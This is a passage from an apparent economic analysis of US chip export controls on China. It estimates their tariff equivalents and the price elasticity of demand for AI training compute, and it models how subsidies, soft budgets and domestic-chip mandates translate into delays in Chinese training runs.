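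Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues (2026), in *From Imposition to Lifting*, argue that the usual regressions are biased because they partly compare newly sanctioned pairs of countries with pairs that were already under sanctions or had just left them. Avoiding those comparisons, they find that complete trade sanctions cut trade between the two countries by 58 percent, and their estimates are about 50 percent larger than the conventional ones. A 58 percent fall is equivalent to a 19 percent tariff if the trade elasticity θ is 5, and a 54 percent tariff if θ is 2. Their regression uses the logarithm of trade, which is undefined at zero, so it omits years in which trade stopped altogether.

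They also found that trade rose above its earlier level after sanctions lasting six years or less ended, but showed little sign of recovering after longer ones. If chips followed the same pattern, Nvidia's Chinese sales would recover only if the controls were lifted soon. Chinese developers' investment in software for Ascend chips could plausibly make the effect last.

The choice of elasticity, θ, can affect a tariff equivalent as much as the estimated fall in trade does. *Economic Sanctions and Agricultural Trade*, by Larch, Luckstead and Yotov, found that complete trade sanctions cut agricultural trade by about 73 percent and gave a tariff equivalent of 38.8 percent, which implies a θ of about 4. A later version has a fall of 67 percent and a tariff equivalent of 25 percent, which implies a θ of about 5. If θ had stayed at 4, the new tariff equivalent would have been 32 percent. Roughly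 half of the revision therefore came from the change in elasticity rather than the new estimate of lost trade.

Kee, Nicita and Olarreaga, in *Estimating trade restrictiveness indices*, applied a related method to tariffs and other barriers in 91 countries. They estimated how much each barrier reduced imports of each product and divided the percentage fall by the elasticity of demand for those imports. This gives nearly the same answer as the formula above for small barriers, but for a 90 percent fall at an elasticity of 5, it gives a tariff equivalent of 18 percent instead of 58 percent. Their model also assumed that a barrier could only reduce imports. *Trade Restrictiveness Indices in Presence of Externalities* reanalysed their data without that assumption and found negative tariff equivalents, meaning that the barriers increased trade, for about 39 percent of the affected product lines.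 Safety standards can increase trade by reassuring buyers. A chip ban doesn't reassure buyers, but its announcement can still raise trade for a while as they hurry to order.

Research on American export controls has concentrated on the sellers. *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study by Crosignani, Han and colleagues, examines American firms whose Chinese customers came under controls on specific advanced technologies. The firms stopped selling to those customers, as Washington intended, but struggled to find replacements at home or in friendly countries, and they lost $130 billion in market value. An earlier version, *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), describes a broad separation of American and Chinese supply chains. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, by Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, reports that affected suppliers' share prices fell as soon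 as the policy came in.

None of this converts into a multiplier for Chinese buyers. A share price reflects the profits investors expect for years ahead, including those from products not yet designed, and a supplier can lose heavily even if its former customer finds a decent substitute. The studies do help estimate the denominator of r, which is predicted trade without controls. Firms that struggled to replace Chinese customers had presumably been selling them a lot, so predicted trade was substantial.

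### Simulating a complete break

Gravity estimates describe trade between pairs of countries, but a barrier between two countries also affects others, and structural trade models capture those effects. The modeller divides the world into countries and industries, records what each industry buys from the others, and chooses elasticities. The model reproduces trade in a base year. The modeller then adds or removes a barrier and solves for the wages, prices and trade flows that bring every market back into balance.

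Felbermayr and colleagues applied this method to Iran, using 130 countries and 57 industries. They estimated that removing the sanctions would raise Iranian real income per person by about 4.2 percent. Neighbouring Armenia would gain the next most, while the United States, France and Britain would be barely affected. *The Cost of Sanctions* (Hinz, 2017) uses a similar approach to calculate the trade lost to sanctions against Iran, Russia and Myanmar, including the trade lost by the countries that imposed them.

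Decoupling scenarios use the same kind of model to calculate the effects of an assumed barrier. Mercatus Center's *Economic Sanctions as a Foreign Policy Instrument* describes a simulation by Kornel Mahlstein and colleagues of a complete embargo on Russia and Belarus. They represented the embargo with import tariffs of 260 percent and export taxes of 95 percent, which were prohibitive in their model. These rates were not measured, and they would not be prohibitive in every model. Under the formula above, an export tax of 95 percent leaves 3.5 percent of trade at θ = 5 but 26 percent at θ = 2. A modeller who represented a chip embargo with the same tax and a low elasticity would unintentionally simulate a leaky one.

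Using 57 industries is also a problem because AI accelerators share an industry with many other electronic goods. A model of this kind is therefore of little use for studying training runs. It is better suited to estimating which countries lose sales and where the trade goes instead.

### Where chip trade defeats the method

Customs classifications are far too coarse to isolate controlled chips. Anderson and van Wincoop describe an international system with roughly 5,000 product categories. An accelerator may cross a border as a bare processor, on a card or inside a server, and each form has a different code that it shares with ordinary computer equipment. If controlled chips made up 5 percent of the trade under one code, a ban that stopped all of them would cut the recorded trade by 5 percent and give a tariff equivalent of 1 percent at θ = 5.

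Chips also reach China through other countries. A smuggled server that leaves Taiwan for Malaysia appears in the statistics as trade with Malaysia, and if the smuggler declares it as something else at the Chinese border, China's statistics don't record it as a server. In the Nvidia example, if indirect shipments equalled direct ones, r would be 0.2 instead of 0.1 and the tariff equivalent would fall from 58 to 38 percent at θ = 5. An analyst can look for unusual growth in trade with likely transit countries, as the estimate for the Emirates did with Iran. But Malaysia was building large data centres of its own, so growth in its server imports isn't proof of smuggling.

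Rented compute never enters trade in goods, because no chip crosses the Chinese border. If rentals supply 24 percent of China's compute, as the Institute for Progress estimated for 2026, a share of 0.2 calculated from chips inside China rises to 0.26 once the analyst counts them, and the tariff equivalent falls from 38 to 31 percent. (Trade in services might record the rent, but it would appear as cloud computing, without any sign of which chips the customer used.)

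Kwon and colleagues' method also assumes that a sanction has no effect before it starts, but buyers who expect a ban will stock up, which inflates the estimated tariff. Suppose a company normally buys 100 servers a quarter. It buys 150 in each of the two quarters before a rule, 50 a quarter for the following year while it uses up its stock, and 75 a quarter after that. Comparing the quarters just before and after the rule gives r = 0.33 and a tariff of 25 percent at θ = 5. The lasting drop from 100 to 75 servers gives r = 0.75 and a tariff of 6 percent. Leaving out the quarters around the announcement would help, but the US government has changed the chip rules so often that few quarters would remain.

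Chips bought earlier keep working, so even a correct r for one quarter's imports is weak evidence of how much compute a developer has that quarter.

China's curbs on the H20 and H200 account for some of the missing trade, but a regression that includes only the date of the American rule will attribute their effect to the American controls. If American controls alone would have left 40 percent of trade and the two governments' controls together left 10 percent, then at θ = 5 the American tariff equivalent is 20 percent and the Chinese one is 32 percent, which compound to 58 percent. This split is valid only if each policy reduces trade by a fixed proportion. If both governments block the same chip outright, removing either block changes nothing, and the data can't show how much of the fall each government caused.

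The H200s waiting in Hong Kong can also distort the estimate, because Hong Kong reports its trade separately from the mainland. They are worth at least $24 billion, as much as the 20 percent assumption predicts for a full quarter of Nvidia's sales in China. An analyst who counts Hong Kong as part of China could conclude that the controls had no effect in a quarter when no mainland developer had used any of these chips.

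Finally, American rules also restrict chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so China's supply shrinks from several countries. The regression's constant for Chinese imports in that year absorbs any fall that all of China's suppliers share. Felbermayr and colleagues describe their own estimates as lower bounds for this reason. With chips, this shared fall could be most of the effect.

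### The 25 percent levy and the implied tariff

If buyers paid the 25 percent levy on the H200 in full, it would leave 33 percent of the trade at θ = 5 and 64 percent at θ = 2. If they actually bought a tenth of what they would otherwise have bought, the implied tariff at θ = 5 is 58 percent. Dividing 1.58 by 1.25 gives about 1.27, so the cap on shipments, the testing, the approved list and Beijing's refusals were together equivalent to a further 27 percent tariff. At θ = 2 they were equivalent to 153 percent. The levy was probably the smaller part of the barrier at either value of θ, and forecasting with 25 percent as the tariff equivalent would have predicted several times as many H200s as Chinese buyers received.

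Anderson and van Wincoop stress that an analyst has to specify what the tariff should be equivalent in. A tariff that cuts the value of trade as much as the controls do may not reduce the buyer's income by the same amount, and a tariff matched to either may not match the loss of usable compute. The price gap per usable FLOP is the best measure of the cost to a particular developer, provided the developer can buy at the quoted price. Gravity estimates are more useful for checking, some years later, whether controls reduced trade across a category of goods, and structural models are more useful for estimating the effects on other countries.

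For forecasting compute, it is usually better to leave r as a share of trade. Converting r into a tariff and back into a quantity with the same elasticity only returns r, and using a different elasticity on the way back can produce a large error. For example, if an analyst uses θ = 5 to convert a 90 percent fall in Nvidia's sales into a 58 percent tariff, then applies that tariff to China's total demand for compute with ε = 0.5, the forecast is a fall of 21 percent. That would be reasonable if Chinese developers could replace nearly all the missing chips at a price 58 percent higher, but the waiting lists for Ascend chips suggest that they could not.

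## Estimating how demand responds to price, with and without state backing

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of ε, the price elasticity of demand, for training compute. The closest evidence, on customers' demand for AI models and developers' choice between chips and researchers, is together consistent with values of ε from about 0.3 to 1.8. If the price of compute doubled, a developer would buy 81 percent as much at the low end of that range and 29 percent as much at the high end. State support makes ε harder to estimate because it can change the price a Chinese developer pays, how strongly the developer responds to that price, and which chips the developer is allowed to buy.

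### Where the demand for compute comes from

A developer buys training compute to make a model that it can sell, show to investors or use in its other products. Economists call this derived demand, because it depends on the demand for something else. The economist John Hicks worked out the standard formula in the 1930s. For a firm that uses compute and researchers, and whose prices follow its costs, it is

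ε = α × η + (1 − α) × σ_L

Here α is compute's share of the firm's costs, η is the price elasticity of demand for its product, and σ_L is the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. The first term covers the sales the firm loses when more expensive compute raises its product's price in proportion to α. The second covers the firm's shift to using more researchers and fewer chips.

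Compute makes up about half of the costs of the largest American AI developers. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses on compute and infrastructure in 2025, or 58 percent. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) puts this spending at $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, which is 53 percent of the total expenses of about $17 billion implied by Anthropic's revenue and operating loss. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* relays press reports that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier.

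An α of 0.55 is therefore reasonable for a developer that pays American prices, but it would be higher for one that pays more. If m is 2 and the developer can't change its mix of chips and people, α rises from 0.55 to 0.71.

### How customers respond to the price of models

Most of the evidence on η comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models and pay by the token. When a company releases a model openly, many cloud firms can host it, and they charge different prices for it. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used those differences to estimate how buyers respond to price. Each of their 32,539 observations is the number of tokens of one open model that one host sold on one day.

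| What the regression holds constant | Price elasticity |
|---|---|
| The date | 0.55 |
| The date and the model | 1.08 |
| The model on that date, and each host's usual sales of the model | 1.11 |

The estimate of 0.55 is too low because better models both cost more and attract more users, which hides part of the effect of price. When the regression compares hosts of the same model, the estimate doubles to 1.11. Its standard error is 0.22, so the data are compatible with values from about 0.7 to 1.5.

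An elasticity of 1.11 is probably too high for a developer's total sales. A host that raises its price by 10 percent loses about 11 percent of its tokens, but many of those customers go to another host of the same model. Demirer and colleagues say that the market-wide elasticity is substantially smaller. OpenRouter's software also automatically sends many requests to cheaper hosts, so part of the response isn't a customer's decision. But the regressions measure only day-to-day changes. Companies may take a year or more to build a cheaper model into their products, so the long-run elasticity could be larger.

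Comparing different models gives a far lower estimate. *State of AI* (2026), which analyses 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, finds that a 10 percent lower price goes with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more usage, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. This estimate has the same flaw as the 0.55, but worse. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost 13 times as much per token as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and still sold about 1.5 times as many tokens, presumably because customers thought it was better. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Google could have raised its price 13-fold and kept its customers.

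Other published figures add little. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives an elasticity of 1.42, but that comes from a simulated price cut and so reflects the simulation's assumptions. The commentator whoisnnamdi, in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, ran regressions on token volumes and got an elasticity of almost exactly one. This agrees with Demirer and colleagues, but both estimates use OpenRouter data, so it isn't independent confirmation.

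OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. Nagle and Yue (2025) put it at just under 1 percent of all sales of model output, and 83 percent of its tokens are in English. They also find that closed models, which only their developers and a few partners can sell, account for about 80 percent of its tokens and cost about six times as much as open ones. Hosts of the same closed model nearly all charge the same price and seldom change it, so Demirer and colleagues could not estimate an elasticity for closed models, which include most frontier models.

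*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin 2025) used daily data on 249 models from January to April 2025 to track how demand changed when a new model came out. It is a preliminary study that Demirer and colleagues have since superseded. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly took users from its predecessor. Gemini 2.0 Flash attracted heavy use without any visible fall in demand for its rivals, so it seems to have expanded the market. Fradkin did not estimate a price elasticity and called the response to price an open question, but the findings matter for training because developers do larger runs to get better models. A developer that expects a better model to bring new customers, and not just move existing ones to it, will be slower to shrink a run when chips become more expensive.

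η plausibly lies between 0.5 and 1.1 in the short run. The upper figure is the estimate for competing hosts, and the lower one is a guess for the whole market, which responds less to price.

### Whether researchers and algorithms can replace chips

Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) provides the only direct estimates of σ_L. They studied whether AI systems that do AI research could keep improving without more chips, which depends on the same trade-off. Using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they tested whether a developer's ratio of research compute to staff rose as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

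Whitfill and Wu first estimated an elasticity of substitution between research compute and labor of 2.58. If that figure is right, doubling the price of compute relative to wages would lead a laboratory to use a sixth as much research compute per employee. In a second version, they assumed that researchers need a number of experiments close to the size of the best current models, so they controlled for training compute. The elasticity fell to −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. On that version, researchers and chips work only in fixed proportions, and hiring more people doesn't make up for missing compute.

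Both estimates depend on the strong assumption that every laboratory spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in every year. Laboratories don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu took this ratio from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The second version therefore tries to explain one-third of training compute divided by staff, using training compute as one of the explanatory variables. Its near-zero result mostly means that headcount didn't follow relative prices once training compute is held fixed. Whitfill and Wu warn that this version could be badly wrong, but they also point out that if the first version were right, adding training compute should not have changed the answer.

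The headcounts include sales and administrative staff, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements. The price of compute also fell throughout the period, and these laboratories were growing for many other reasons. An estimate from a decade of falling prices may not apply to a developer whose compute suddenly doubles in price.

The formula shows how much depends on this dispute. With α at 0.55, it gives these values of ε.

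| | σ_L = 0 | σ_L = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|
| η = 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| η = 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

Switching between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates changes ε by about 1.2, while the whole range for customers' behaviour changes it by only 0.3. For a large training run in the next year or so, the low values seem more plausible, because researchers can run fewer experiments by choosing them better, but their work can't replace the computation in the final run.

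Given time, developers can reduce the amount of arithmetic a model needs. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that training costs at American firms were 63 times those at Chinese firms. It attributes the gap to differences in model design, because the difference in price per FLOP was statistically insignificant (p = 0.228). This is some evidence that Chinese developers have replaced compute with engineering. However, a statistically insignificant difference in price could still be a real one. If Chinese firms paid twice as much per FLOP, they used 1/126 as many FLOPs as American firms, so engineering reduced their compute use by more than the 63-fold cost gap suggests.

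Laboratories may also become less able to replace compute with people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models research in which AI agents do part of the work, and lists experimental compute and training compute as possible bottlenecks. Because agents run on chips, a Chinese laboratory that uses them for some of its research pays the higher chip price for that work as well as for its experiments, and gains less by switching between the two.

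### Why a training run is an unusual purchase

Hicks's formula assumes that a firm uses compute in every unit it sells. That fits inference, where each answer needs its own FLOPs, but a developer pays for a training run once, before selling anything, and the size of the run affects the model's quality. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) represents this by letting the price customers will pay per token fall with the number of tokens sold and rise with the model's quality, with diminishing returns.

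A simplified version shows what this means for ε. Suppose revenue grows with training compute C as C^b, where b is less than one. A developer that wants the highest profit adds compute until the last dollar spent brings in one more dollar of revenue. Solving for C gives

C ∝ p^(−1/(1−b)), so ε = 1 / (1 − b)

If a run ten times larger raises revenue by 26 percent, b is 0.1 and ε is 1.1. If it doubles revenue, b is 0.3 and ε is 1.4. In this model ε can't be less than one, which contradicts the low values above.

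The contradiction disappears if a slightly worse model earns much less. Suppose a run costs $100 million at American prices and will bring in $250 million if the model matches its rivals and nothing if it doesn't. The developer will do the full run at any m up to 2.5, so its ε is zero in that range, and will cancel the run above 2.5. Real developers are somewhere between these cases, and a laboratory racing for the frontier is closer to all-or-nothing than a company training a modest model for its own shopping app. An elasticity measured from small price changes could badly mislead in the all-or-nothing case, because the developer would seem not to care about price until it dropped out.

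Start-ups funded by investors are a simpler case. A company that has raised a fixed sum for compute and can't raise more has an ε of exactly one. Mo and Baptista reported that the Beijing developer Zhipu spent 2.1 billion yuan on research and development in the first half of 2026, more than twice its revenue of 954 million yuan. Its research spending rose by 36.6 percent from a year earlier, and its revenue by 400 percent. CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026) lists fees to outside computing suppliers as one cause of an earlier rise in research spending. For now, Zhipu's compute budget depends more on how much investors will put in than on its revenue.

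Long contracts push ε towards zero in the short run. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has at least $518 billion of infrastructure obligations over about a decade, roughly 80 percent of which is non-cancellable or payable whether or not it uses the capacity. A developer with contracts like these can cut almost nothing when the market price rises, so it responds when it signs its next contract.

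A developer with more customers than it can serve will also pay much more for compute before it cuts back. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that customer demand exceeds its available compute. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 early in 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. If it had paid twice as much for its compute that quarter, it would still have taken in $1.04 per dollar. This is an average, and the last chip it bought may have earned less. Zhipu has much less room to absorb a price increase.

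For the largest training runs over the next year or so, sensible values of ε are 0.3 to 0.6 for a rich company and 1 for a start-up with fixed funding. Over several years, ε probably rises above 1 for both, as developers hire, redesign their models and drop marginal projects. These values are judgements, because no study has observed a developer's training runs before and after a price rise unrelated to its own plans.

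### What Chinese companies' spending shows

Chinese technology companies spent far more in 2026 than in 2025, while the price of their compute was rising. Tencent's capital spending in the third quarter rose by 225 percent from a year earlier to 65.1 billion yuan, according to UA.News' *Chinese tech company Tencent warns of AI model delay*, which relays the Anadolu Agency. Alibaba's rose by 60 percent to 50.5 billion yuan, CNA reported. These increases don't by themselves show that demand is inelastic, even though a higher price, all else equal, raises total spending only if ε is below one.

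That conclusion would be valid only if nothing else had changed. Let S be the factor by which spending grew, p the factor by which the price of compute grew, and G the factor by which purchases would have grown had the price stayed the same. Then

S = G × p^(1−ε), so ε = 1 + (ln G − ln S) / ln p

S is 3.25 for Tencent and 1.6 for Alibaba. As an illustration, suppose the average price of a usable FLOP doubled for both companies. In fact, the price of smuggled servers rose much more than that, and the price of rented ones much less.

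| Growth in demand at constant prices (G) | ε implied for Tencent | ε implied for Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| 2 times | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 3.25 times | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 times | 1.6 | 2.6 |

The same spending figures are compatible with almost any elasticity. The −0.7 would mean that Tencent bought more because the price rose, so its demand must have grown. The many indicators of G disagree. Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and compute services rose by 53 percent in the year to September 2026, Zhipu's sales grew fivefold in the year to June, and several Chinese developers saw token use grow six- or sevenfold within a few months. None of these indicators measures how much compute a company would have bought at last year's price.

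Knowing the number of chips would remove some of the difficulty, because spending on chips divided by their number gives the price actually paid. Total capital spending can't be used as the spending figure, because it includes buildings, power equipment and ordinary servers, and may leave out rent for machines abroad.

Budgets for 2027 are more informative because they respond to a specific event, the American rule on remote access. According to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, Tencent was already considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget of at least 30 billion yuan to domestic suppliers, and would move most of it if it lost access altogether.

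Suppose Tencent would have paid an m of 1.1 for Nvidia capacity and pays 2.5 for Ascends. Thirty billion yuan spent entirely on Nvidia would buy what 27 billion buys at American prices. If half of it goes to Ascends, it buys only about 20 billion yuan's worth, 28 percent less. To keep its compute unchanged, Tencent would have to spend 34 billion yuan on Ascends instead of 15 billion.

Tencent probably moved a fixed sum from one supplier to another because it doesn't expect to be able to buy more Ascends, given the queue for them, and not because its ε is one. It could afford the extra 19 billion yuan, which is less than a third of what it invested in a single quarter. The Straits Times also reports that three people familiar with the matter expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow. Attributing the whole fall in spending to price would give an ε well above one, when the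 cause is largely the limit on supply. The sources are anonymous, and the companies were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule.

The November rule could still produce the best estimate of ε so far. It raised the cost of compute within days, for reasons unrelated to customers' demand for Chinese models, and it affected some developers more than others. Comparing the compute of developers that rented most abroad, such as Alibaba and Moonshot, with that of developers that had mostly bought chips at home would cancel out the demand growth common to both groups. The comparison requires data on the amount of compute, which the companies don't publish, and it works only for developers that could have bought more domestic chips and chose not to.

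### Three kinds of state backing

Chinese subsidies, soft budgets and orders to buy domestic chips affect different parts of the model, and the orders make compute more expensive. Most writing on the controls groups them together as state support and treats that as a single reason why price doesn't matter.

**Subsidies lower the price the buyer pays.** If the state pays a share t of the bill, a developer facing a price multiplier of m responds as though the multiplier were m × (1 − t). With m = 3 and a 50 percent subsidy, the buyer pays 1.5 times the American price. The table assumes a run that would cost $100 million at American prices and ε = 0.5, with amounts in millions of dollars.

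| | No subsidy | 50 percent subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier the buyer pays | 3 | 1.5 |
| Compute bought, as a share of the full run | 58% | 82% |
| Paid by the developer | $173 | $122 |
| Paid by the state | $0 | $122 |
| Total cost | $173 | $245 |

The developer buys 41 percent more compute, but only $72 million of the state's $122 million subsidy pays for the increase. The other $50 million replaces money the developer would have spent anyway. The share that pays for extra compute rises from none of the subsidy at an ε of zero to all of it at an ε of one. Subsidies therefore add the least compute for the developers most determined to do the run, who are also the most likely to receive them.

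China as a whole still pays the multiplier of 3, so an estimate of what the controls cost China should use that figure. An estimate of how much later a developer trains its model should use the 1.5.

In July 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of vouchers that companies can use to rent chips. That amount is less than 1 percent of Tencent's capital spending in one quarter. Under measures published in December 2024, Shenzhen offers up to 500 million yuan a year in training vouchers. These cover up to half of a contract, or 60 percent for start-ups, with a limit of 10 million yuan per company. A developer with a 700 million yuan contract gets 1.4 percent of its money back and nothing towards an additional chip, because it has already reached the limit. Such a voucher can keep a small company going without affecting the size of a frontier run.

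The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that use Chinese chips. Under the earlier pricing assumptions, electricity is only about a tenth of the cost of an Ascend cluster, so halving the bill lowers m against the B300 from 2.5 to about 2.4. If Ascend servers draw twice as much power as assumed, halving the bill lowers m from 2.8 to 2.5.

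The largest sums go to chipmakers. China's third chip fund has 344 billion yuan, and in December 2025 Bloomberg reported that Beijing was considering another 200 billion to 500 billion yuan in incentives for the industry. The upper figure equals almost two years of Tencent's capital spending at its third-quarter 2026 rate. This money pays for factories and equipment, so it doesn't reduce what buyers pay for chips this year. It could lower m and raise the ceiling once the factories are running.

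**Soft budgets lower ε.** The Hungarian economist János Kornai coined the term "soft budget constraint" to describe firms in socialist economies that expected the state to cover their losses. In *The Soft Budget Constraint* (1986), he argued that such firms pay less attention to prices because an expensive mistake doesn't put them out of business. Unlike a subsidy, which is a known discount on each purchase, a soft budget is an expectation of rescue with no fixed limit.

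A subsidy and an expected rescue can look identical from outside. Suppose a developer pays the full multiplier of 3 but expects the state to rescue it, so its ε is 0.2 instead of 0.5. It buys 80 percent of the full run, while the subsidised developer in the example, with an ε of 0.5, buys 82 percent. Total spending is also almost the same, at about $240 million. Only the accounts would show the difference, and a rescue appears in them years later, if at all.

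Whether a budget is soft depends on who pays if the investment fails, not on losses alone. Anthropic lost more than $8 billion on its operations in 2025, and private investors covered it in the hope of a profit. A state-owned data-centre company probably expects help from the state, and a laboratory that Beijing considers strategic might too. A 60 billion yuan national AI fund, set up in January 2025, gives the state a way to provide it. Tencent and Alibaba behave more like companies that answer to shareholders. Tencent's adjusted operating profit fell by 6 percent in the third quarter and its spending is expected to fall in 2027, while Alibaba may build fewer data centres than it had planned. An ε suitable for a ministry's project would overstate how much compute these two companies will buy.

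**Orders to buy domestic chips raise m.** Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and to remove foreign ones from projects less than 30 percent complete. For an operator that could have used Nvidia chips at an m of 1.1, an order to use Ascends at 2.5 more than doubles the cost of compute. The state would have to pay 56 percent of the bill to bring the operator's cost back to what it would have been with Nvidia chips. Halving the electricity price covers only a small part of that.

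A government order that applies to half of a company's chips raises its average m to 1.8, but the effect on its largest training run depends on whether it can reserve the Nvidia half for training and serve customers with the Ascends. Inference seems easier than training for Chinese chips, so such an order may have little effect on that run. Part of any wedge measured in China after 2025 comes from Beijing's orders, and lifting the American controls wouldn't remove that part.

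All three can affect a single company. Suppose its m is 2 without state involvement, an order to buy Chinese chips raises that to 2.5, a subsidy pays 30 percent of the bill, and the expectation of support lowers ε from 0.5 to 0.3. The company's m after the subsidy is 1.75, and it buys 85 percent of what it would at American prices, compared with 71 percent without the state. With the order but neither kind of support, it would buy 63 percent.

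### What a subsidy does when chips are scarce

These calculations assume the developer can buy more chips at the going price. How much of a subsidy turns into compute depends on the elasticity of supply, e, the percentage by which sellers increase deliveries when the price rises by one percent. If the state pays a share t of the bill, the price sellers receive is multiplied by (1 − t)^(−ε/(ε+e)), and the quantity by that factor raised to the power e. The table shows the effect of a 50 percent subsidy when ε is 0.5.

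| Elasticity of supply (e) | Price sellers receive | Compute bought |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | unchanged | +41% |
| 2 | +15% | +32% |
| 0.5 | +41% | +19% |
| 0 (a ceiling) | +100% | no change |

In the last row the subsidy doubles the price and adds no compute. In the earlier example, developers want 100 units at the American price but can get only 40. With ε at 0.5, the market-clearing price is 6.25 times the American price. Under the subsidy, sellers can charge 12.5 times the American price, because the state pays half and developers still pay 6.25 times. If each unit costs $1 at the American price, the state spends $250, all of which goes to the sellers.

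Huawei hasn't raised its prices to that level, so a subsidy would mostly lengthen the queue for its chips. Suppose the 40 units are all Ascends at a fixed price of 2.5. Developers want 63 of them without a subsidy and 89 with one, so unmet demand grows from 23 units to 49. Soft budgets have the same effect. Kornai thought they were a main cause of the chronic shortages in socialist economies, because firms that don't fear high bills order more than suppliers can make. Part of the year-long wait for Ascends may come from such orders, although American limits on Chinese factories would produce a queue even without those orders.

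Subsidies can still change who gets the chips. Suppose two laboratories with equal demand share the 40 units, 20 each, and the state pays half of one laboratory's bill. The price rises from $6.25 to about $9.10. The favoured laboratory gets 23 units and the other gets 17, and the state pays about $107. The state could achieve the same split at no cost by instructing Huawei to deliver 23 units to the favoured laboratory.

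## Turning the price rise into delay or extra spending

A Chinese developer that pays twice the American price for compute can train a given model on schedule for twice the money, train it about five months late within its planned budget, or do something in between. The price elasticity of demand, ε, determines which it does, and the length of the delay depends on how fast training runs are growing.

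### The delay formula

Let g be the factor by which the largest training runs grow each year. A permitted buyer does a run of size 1 today. A denied buyer with the same ambitions does a run of size m^(−ε), which grows to m^(−ε) × g^T after T years. It reaches size 1 when

m^(−ε) × g^T = 1, so T = ε × ln m / ln g

On any given date, it spends m^(1−ε) times what it would have spent at American prices.

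Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, puts g at 5 for frontier language models since 2020. With m = 2 and ε = 1, the delay T is 0.693 / 1.609 = 0.43 years, or 5.2 months. Frontier runs double in size in the same time, so at ε = 1 each doubling of the price adds a delay of one doubling time. The table gives the delay in months and the change in spending.

| m | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 |
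|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0, +20% | 0.7, +10% | 1.4, 0% | 2.0, −9% |
| 2 | 0, +100% | 2.6, +41% | 5.2, 0% | 7.8, −29% |
| 4 | 0, +300% | 5.2, +100% | 10.3, 0% | 15.5, −50% |
| 10 | 0, +900% | 8.6, +216% | 17.2, 0% | 25.8, −68% |

The spending figures compare budgets on the same date, so a delayed run can cost more even where they show zero. At m = 2 and ε = 1, the denied buyer does the run 5.2 months late and pays 1.7 times what the permitted buyer paid, even though chips have become about 16 percent cheaper per unit of compute. It can afford this because its budget has grown in the meantime.

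T depends on the logarithm of m, so moderate errors in pricing change T only a little. If the true multiplier is 2.4 and an analyst uses 2, the estimated delay is 1.4 months too short at ε = 1 and 0.7 months too short at ε = 0.5.

The formula assumes that without controls the denied buyer would have done runs as large as the permitted buyer's. Chinese developers had less money and less experience in 2022, so T measures the delay the controls add, not the developers' whole lag behind the American frontier.

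Slower growth makes every delay longer, because the denied buyer takes more time to make up the same shortfall. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of only 2.5 a year. Training runs can outgrow chip sales only temporarily, by taking a larger share of the chips. CNAS (2026) argued in May that chip production would probably limit the growth of AI compute for at least another year. If g fell to 2.5, the delay at m = 2 and ε = 1 would rise from 5.2 months to 9.1.

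### When the wedge keeps growing

A fixed m gives a fixed delay. But a denied buyer that can get only today's chips falls further behind each time permitted buyers get better ones. If m grows by a factor w each year, the denied buyer's runs grow by g × w^(−ε) a year instead of g, and

T = ε × ln m / (ln g − ε × ln w)

Here m is the multiplier's value on the date of the permitted run that the denied buyer is trying to match. In the table, m starts at 2 and rises 49 percent a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate of how fast chip performance per dollar has improved since 2023.

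| Permitted run takes place | m on that date | Delay at ε = 0.5 | Delay at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2.0 | 2.9 months | 6.9 months |
| In one year | 3.0 | 4.6 | 10.8 |
| In two years | 4.4 | 6.3 | 14.8 |
| In three years | 6.6 | 8.0 | 18.7 |

Even the first row is worse than the fixed-wedge result, because the wedge keeps growing while the buyer catches up. At ε = 1, the delay then lengthens by about four months every year.

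A rate of 49 percent is a worst case, since it would require the denied buyer's chips not to improve. If they improve by 20 percent a year, m rises by 24 percent a year and the delay at ε = 1 lengthens by about two months a year. If China's chipmakers catch up, as ITIF expects, w falls below one and the delay shrinks. If m falls by 20 percent a year, the delay at ε = 1 shortens by 1.5 months a year.

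### The CNAS projection

The fullest early calculation of this kind is by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security. Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, assumed that a denied buyer could never get better chips than those of 2020, the year Nvidia released the A100, but could buy as many of those as it wanted. Chip performance per dollar doubles every 2.1 years in his model, so the cost penalty is

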